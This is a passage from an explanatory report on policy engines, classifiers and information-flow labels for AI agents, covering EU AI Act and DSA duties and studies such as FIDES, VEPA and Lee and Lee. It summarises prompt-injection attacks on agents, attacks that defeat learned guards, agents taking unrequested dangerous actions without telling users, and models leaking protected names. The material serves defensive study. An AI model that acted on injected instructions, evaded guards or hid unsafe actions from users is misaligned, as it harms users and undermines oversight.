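| A solver that draws conclusions from rules in a logic language | Possibly, as a logic-based approach | Argued |
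| A whole engine with one rule that tests a trained classifier's score | Probably, because people didn't define all of its logic | Argued |

Microsoft's "semantic intent classifier" may well belong in the third row, if it is a list of patterns, as other documents suggest. An engine with a trained classifier can't avoid the definition by being deterministic, because the definition doesn't mention determinism. But the label often makes little practical difference because, according to the guidelines, the Act imposes no duties on the vast majority of AI systems.

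### The AI Act's duty on feedback loops

The EU AI Act's strictest duties short of a ban apply to high-risk systems, which include certain safety components of regulated products and systems for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring. A shop's filter for rude replies wouldn't normally be high-risk, but an engine that rejects job applicants based on a learned score could be.

Article 15(4) addresses retraining most directly. Developers of high-risk systems that "continue to learn" after release must prevent feedback loops, in which biased outputs affect the system's later inputs, or make them as unlikely as possible. The shop's retraining on its own blocks would fit this description if its system were high-risk.

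It is disputed whether the duty covers ordinary retraining. Recital 12 describes adaptiveness as self-learning that changes a system's behaviour while it is in use. A vendor whose engineers retrain the classifier every month and then install a frozen copy could argue that no version learns after release. The feedback loop would be just as harmful, so a regulator could reasonably reject that argument. Even if the vendor is right, Article 15 still requires high-risk systems to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle and their instructions to state how accurate they are.

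None of these high-risk duties apply yet in December 2026. They were due to start in August, but White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) reports that an amending law took effect on July 27. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postpones the duties to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for regulated products. The definition of an AI system has already applied since February 2025.

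The high-risk rules will generally cover a system already in use on the relevant date only if its design later changes significantly, though systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030. It is disputed whether retraining a classifier on new data, without changing its structure, counts as a change in design.

### What platforms have to report and tell users

The Digital Services Act covers companies that carry or store information for their users. It defines content moderation as action against content those users provide. The Act can therefore cover a social network's engine for checking posts, but not a company's engine for checking its own agent's payments.

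Article 15 requires yearly reports on automated moderation, with "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error". Most small companies are exempt. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) criticised the word "accuracy" as too vague, partly because the share of correct predictions can mislead when violations are rare. In the earlier example where 0.1% of calls were violations, the classifier had an accuracy of 99.0%, although only 8.7% of its blocks were correct. A classifier that flagged nothing would have had an accuracy of 99.9%.

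The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) partly fixes this problem. Since July 2025, companies have had to report accuracy, precision and recall separately for each type of moderation system, such as each classifier. The largest platforms must also break these figures down by language. A company using the classifier in the example would have to report the 8.7% as the classifier's precision.

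The regulation requires companies to describe how they calculated these figures, but doesn't prescribe a common set of test labels. DSA Observatory's *The Missing Metrics in DSA Content Moderation Transparency* argues that counting an automated system's decisions can't show whether they were right without human judgement. A platform could still improve its reported precision by counting every unappealed removal as correct.

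A single figure can also hide a change of classifier halfway through the reporting period. Companies must describe substantive changes that "would have changed the previously-reported numbers", which arguably include retraining a classifier, but they don't have to report separate figures for each version.

Under Article 17 of the Act, a company that restricts a user's post must tell the user why, how to challenge the decision, and whether it used automation to detect the post or make the decision. AgentCore's error message wouldn't be enough, because it gave only the policy's name and the fact that the policy had blocked the message. The article doesn't expressly require the company to disclose the score, the threshold or the classifier's version.

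Article 20 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to have qualified staff supervise decisions on complaints, and forbids making those decisions solely by automated means. A platform therefore can't let the classifier that blocked a post decide the appeal on its own. People disagree about how much a reviewer must do, since a reviewer could simply approve a model's recommendation.

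## Tests of designs that remove, bound or govern the classifier

A company that has to explain a classifier's scores, or report how often they are wrong, may prefer to depend on them less. Some recent designs reduce this dependence, though all of them still rely partly on learned judgement. Some replace the question given to the classifier with one that a program can answer from records. Others keep a learned component but restrict what it can output, or require a person to approve its labels before any rule uses them.

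### Labels for where text came from

Suppose a shop tells its agent to forward a complaint about a kettle to the warehouse manager. A classifier would have to judge whether the complaint contains a hidden instruction. Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), avoids that judgment by recording where text came from. It attaches two labels to each piece of data. One marks the data as trusted or untrusted, and the other lists who may read it. When data is combined, the result takes the stricter of each label. If Ann and Bob may read one file, and Bob and Carla another, only Bob may read a text that draws on both.

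The complaint comes from outside the shop, so it is untrusted. FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the agent's planning model only the variable's name. The agent can pass the variable to the email tool without reading it, so an instruction hidden in the complaint never reaches the planning model. If the task calls for a summary, a second model without access to tools writes one, and FIDES stores it in another variable. The agent can also open a variable, but its whole conversation then becomes untrusted. Under the basic policies, the engine permits consequential actions, such as payments, only from a trusted conversation, and lets data out only if every recipient is allowed to read it. FIDES takes each label as given, whereas Solko-Breslin and colleagues calculate the chance that a file is sensitive.

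Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with attacks hidden in the data. An ordinary agent running GPT-4o carried out 152 attacks. FIDES carried out 21 when no engine enforced the policies, and none when one did. But the ordinary agent also carried out none under enforcement, so hiding text in variables wasn't needed to stop the attacks. It mainly helped the agent to finish more of its work when there were no attacks:

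| Tasks completed | Office | Travel | Banking | Messaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no enforcement | 75% | 70% | 99% | 93% |
| Ordinary agent, policies enforced | 37% | 73% | 38% | 20% |
| FIDES, policies enforced | 59% | 41% | 53% | 48% |

Part of the remaining loss came from the model. With OpenAI's o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks. FIDES failed other tasks by design, such as when it refused to make a payment after reading instructions in an untrusted file.

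#### Who assigns the first label

The engine can only be as reliable as the labels it starts with. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. This is a clean test of the mechanism, but an organization using the engine has no list of the fields its attackers will use. Some labels are easy to assign, because mail servers can authenticate a sender and anything from the open web is untrusted. Other labels are guesses, such as an email's permitted readers, which the researchers inferred from its sender and recipients although someone may have shared it more widely.

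They also mention that a system might relabel a document as trusted after a prompt-injection classifier has checked it, and warn that relying on such detectors could weaken the guarantees. A classifier's mistakes would do the most damage here. If it missed a hidden instruction, the agent could read the instruction and make a payment from a conversation that the engine still counted as trusted.

A person can do the relabelling instead. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) extends FIDES so that the agent can ask the user to vouch for a text. If an email lists ten jobs, the user approves the email once instead of approving ten actions. With OpenAI's o4-mini, the new agent needed about 19 approvals on AgentDojo, compared with 37 for FIDES, and completed slightly fewer tasks (73% against 76%). The researchers did not test the agent with people,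 but assumed that users would approve legitimate requests and stop malicious ones. If the email also contains a hidden eleventh job, a user who vouches for the email without noticing it approves that job too.

#### What labels of origin can't decide

In one banking task, the user asked the agent to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. The agent guessed that a large payment was suspicious and changed the password without reading the payment's description. Costa and colleagues point out that this broke no policy, because the agent had read only trusted fields. Kolluri and colleagues acknowledge that label checks don't protect against a model that misunderstands its task.

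Labels of origin also don't show what a text means. Knowing that the shop's own agent wrote the reply about the kettle doesn't show whether the reply is abusive. *From Alignment to Access Control* (Baracaldo, 2026), an IBM framework paper without experiments, separates concrete policies from fuzzy ones. A program can enforce a list of forbidden words, but a policy such as "prevent hateful speech" needs a trained model. Baracaldo recommends deterministic enforcement wherever the policy is concrete enough.

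This is sensible advice, but a policy can look more concrete than it is. Baracaldo lists "Remove SSN and names" as a concrete policy that pattern matching can enforce. Pattern matching catches most Social Security numbers, but not names such as Adomite.

### Rules that change over a fixed vocabulary

FIDES needs someone to write its policies in advance. *VEPA* (Nguyen, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns its rules from feedback during use. A language model first converts each agent action into a record with eight fields, including the action, data, recipient and authorisation, each with a value from a fixed list. Rules then test only these values. For example, a rule might refuse any action where the data is "confidential" and the recipient is "external".

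After each batch of actions, the system receives the right answers for some of them, and a second language model proposes changes to the rules. A program rejects any change that uses an undefined field or means two rules could give opposite answers for the same record. It also replays past cases to find changes that fix recent mistakes without breaking earlier correct decisions.

A rule that passes these checks still has no effect until enough cases support it. If s cases support a rule and none contradict it, the system's median estimate of its error rate is

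1 − 0.5^(1/(s + 1))

The default limit is 5%, which a rule meets after 13 supporting cases. One contradiction raises the requirement to about 32. This is a fairly low bar, because after 13 cases the same statistical model still gives a 49% chance that the rule's true error rate is above 5%. The estimate may also be optimistic, because some of the 13 cases may have prompted the rule.

Nguyen and colleagues compared VEPA with four other adaptive systems on a mixture of three agent-safety benchmarks. LiSA and AGrail store lessons in ordinary language for a model to interpret. RIPPER and Hoeffding Tree are conventional rule-learning programs that received the same parsed records as VEPA. The last column shows how often updates caused errors on cases that every system had previously decided correctly.

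| System | Final F1 score | Correct decisions that became wrong |
|---|---|---|
| VEPA | 0.86 | 3.8% |
| LiSA | 0.80 | 8.5% |
| RIPPER | 0.79 | 12.7% |
| AGrail | 0.78 | 7.5% |
| Hoeffding Tree | 0.76 | 6.6% |

Checking the updates clearly helped, since VEPA's F1 score fell by 0.13 when the researchers removed the program that checks them. But the scores in the table cover only actions that VEPA's active rules could decide, which probably favours VEPA. In separate tests on each benchmark, those rules covered 80% to 89% of new actions by the end. The rest have to go to a fallback, for which the researchers used a language model.

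#### The step before the guarantee

Nguyen and colleagues claim determinism only once the record exists. As with ToolGuardian's solver, exact rules can still give a wrong answer if a fact is wrong. They acknowledge that the parser can make mistakes and that hostile text could influence it, but they don't report its error rate. The F1 score combines the parser's errors with those of the rules.

The parser can also return "unknown", which can satisfy negative conditions by mistake. A rule that allows an email when the recipient is "not external" also allows it when the recipient is "unknown", unless the rule excludes that value too. Microsoft's draft specification has a similar weakness with missing fields.

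The fixed vocabulary keeps the rules checkable, but it limits what they can cover. VEPA can handle a new attack that appears as a new combination of known values. If the danger depends on something that no field records, such as whether a message imitates the customer's bank, someone has to extend the vocabulary before VEPA can handle it.

### Reviewing a label as carefully as a rule

VEPA checks changes to rules, but changing a label can have the same effect as changing a rule. *Subjects, Not Authors* (Lee and Lee, 2026) studies systems in which companies exchange trade documents under machine-readable contracts. Each field in a document belongs to one of three classes: public facts, commercial quantities or identities. A contract might let a customs agent read the first two classes but require the system to hide identities.

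An AI agent could draft these classes to save work. If it moved "consignee", the company receiving the goods, from identities to public facts, the change would look like a corrected label to a busy reviewer. The contract's text would stay the same, but the system would stop hiding the consignee's name and would allow lookups it used to refuse. Lee and Lee conclude that agents may propose classes but only people should approve them.

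They tested 90 edits on a model of one such contract, evaluating 344,512 possible requests before and after each edit. Six of the edits changed only a field's class. Each of the six let through 64 or 80 requests that the contract had blocked, depending on the new class. A check that compared only the policy text passed all six. A check that sent every change of class to two reviewers necessarily flagged all six.

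Eighty requests are about 0.02% of the total, so an operator who watched only the overall share of allowed requests would probably have missed the change. The total covers every combination the researchers defined, not real traffic, so this percentage doesn't show how many real users such an edit would affect.

The stricter check creates more work for reviewers. In an earlier set of 380 drafts, most of them attacks, it raised the share needing extra review from 37% to 71%. Lee and Lee estimate a rise from 5% to 17% if nine in ten drafts are harmless and a tenth of the harmless ones change a class. A central team would need one reviewer for every 20 to 138 companies, depending on how many drafts the companies submit. Lee and Lee didn't test whether reviewers would recognise a harmful change, and they haven't yet built the central registry that would hold the approved classes.

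Even a correct class protects only the field it belongs to. In another test, a filter based on the contract kept identities from the agent's model in all 105 cases where they were in named fields. It exposed the identity in all seven harder cases where a detectable identity was outside those fields, such as in free text or a scan. If a clerk types the consignee's name into the "remarks" box, the system needs a classifier or a person to find it.

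### Treating a new classifier as a new policy

A person can reasonably review the class assigned to a field, because one decision covers every document that uses that field. A toxicity classifier labels each message separately, and nobody can approve a million labels a day. The operator can instead review each new version of the classifier, as it would a change to the rules.

Before installing a new version of the classifier, the operator runs the old and new versions on the same saved messages, passes the scores through the same rules and compares the verdicts. This requires that the operator has kept the old version or that the vendor still offers it. The saved messages should include some that the engine blocked, with the right answers supplied by reviewers or by a random release like Stripe's. Before the comparison, running the old version twice shows how many verdicts change even when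 the version stays the same.

#### More accurate, with 2% of verdicts reversed

Suppose the test set has 10,000 messages, of which 9,000 are acceptable and 1,000 are violations. The old classifier wrongly blocks 300 acceptable messages and misses 200 violations, so its accuracy is 95.0%. The new one reverses 200 verdicts, or 2%:

| Change in verdict | Acceptable messages | Violations |
|---|---|---|
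| From block to allow | 110 (corrected) | 50 (new errors) |
| From allow to block | 20 (new errors) | 20 (corrected) |

The update corrects 130 errors and introduces 70. In general,

change in accuracy = (errors corrected − errors introduced) / number of messages

Here that is 60/10,000, so accuracy rises to 95.6%. Reviewers need to label only the 200 reversed verdicts to measure the improvement, because the other 9,800 are unchanged and don't affect it.

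Wrongful blocks fall from 300 to 210, but missed violations rise from 200 to 230. An operator who looked only at accuracy would install a classifier that lets through 15% more violations. If the engine handles a million messages a day and they resemble the test set, 20,000 verdicts a day will change, and 7,000 of them will be new errors.

Which verdicts changed also matters. If 40 of the 50 newly missed violations are threats in Japanese, the operator could keep the old classifier for Japanese messages or have a person review them. A small test set may not reveal such a problem. If none of the verdicts change on 30 Japanese threats, the true rate of change could still be almost 10% (the upper limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval).

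An operator could require that a new version of the classifier still block a short list of clear violations, and that someone review every new error before release. This would be more practical than requiring that no verdict ever change, which would preserve every old mistake. The operator can then use a logging-only mode to see how the new version handles current traffic.

The log should record the score, the threshold, and the versions of the rules and classifier for each decision. If a user complains, an operator that has kept copies of the rules and classifier can tell whether a different version would have changed the verdict, which Perspective's customers couldn't do.

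Some evidence suggests that comparing decisions before and after a change works. VEPA includes replay of past cases as one part of its system, which turned fewer correct decisions into wrong ones than its competitors did. Lee and Lee's comparison revealed changes that the policy text didn't show. But both experiments changed rules or field classes rather than retraining a classifier. Retraining can change a classifier's verdict on any message, so a fixed test set probably reveals less about a retrained classifier than replay does about a readable rule.

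### A narrow classifier or an agent that judges itself

This testing is worthwhile only if a classifier beneath fixed rules is safer than the obvious alternative, an agent that learns from experience and judges its own actions. The main argument for the classifier is that its task is narrow. It answers one question with a few possible outputs, so an operator can run it on thousands of saved messages and count the mistakes. An engineer can also work out in advance what the engine will do with each output, whereas nobody can list everything an agent might write or do.

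Restricting the second model to a small set of answers also limits what an attacker can do. In an example from Costa and colleagues, the model reads the user's emails and reports only whether one of them requests a meeting. A hostile email could cause a false "yes", but it couldn't pass on an order to send money. The protection weakens with each added question, since ten yes-or-no answers have 1,024 possible combinations. Costa and colleagues left this restriction out of the version they tested, so their results don't show how much it helps.

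The evidence that agents are unreliable judges of themselves is better. Lee and Lee told several models to keep protected names secret, then tried to extract the names in 895 conversations. The models revealed a name 52 times, including 27 times when they quoted it while refusing the request. Baracaldo cites a study in which about 65% of the agent runs that met ordinary problems, such as a missing file, led to dangerous actions. In more than half of the dangerous failures, the user never heard about the unsafe behaviour. Baracaldo argues that a model shouldn't guard itself, because it may bring the same weaknesses to both jobs.

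But these findings are stronger evidence for independent controls in general than for classifiers. In Lee and Lee's other tests, a filter on named fields kept the names secret without a learned model. Separate learned guards can fail too. Baracaldo reports that the FragFuse attack defeated three of them, and Kolluri and colleagues cite a study that bypassed more than a dozen learned defences. A narrow output limits what an attacker gains from a mistake, but it doesn't make the mistake harder to cause.

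The classifier's errors are also concentrated in the cases users are most likely to dispute, such as blunt replies, ambiguous requests and possible attacks. Suppose an engine handles 10,000 calls and settles 9,500 correctly from amounts, roles and other records. The classifier decides the remaining 500 and gets 50 wrong. The engine is then right 99.5% of the time, but wrong in one in ten of the cases that depend on judgement. An agent might handle some of those cases better because it can ask the customer what they meant, while a classifier has to choose from its list.

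None of these studies compares the two designs directly. VEPA comes closest because it outperformed two adaptive guards that rely on language models. However, those guards evaluated another agent's actions.

The case for the classifier is strongest when it can only narrow what the fixed rules permit, as in Sapien. The case is much weaker when the classifier can allow something the rules would otherwise block, for example by relabelling a document as trusted. An operator can restrict the agent's own judgement in the same way, by letting the agent stop an action it doubts but never override a block.
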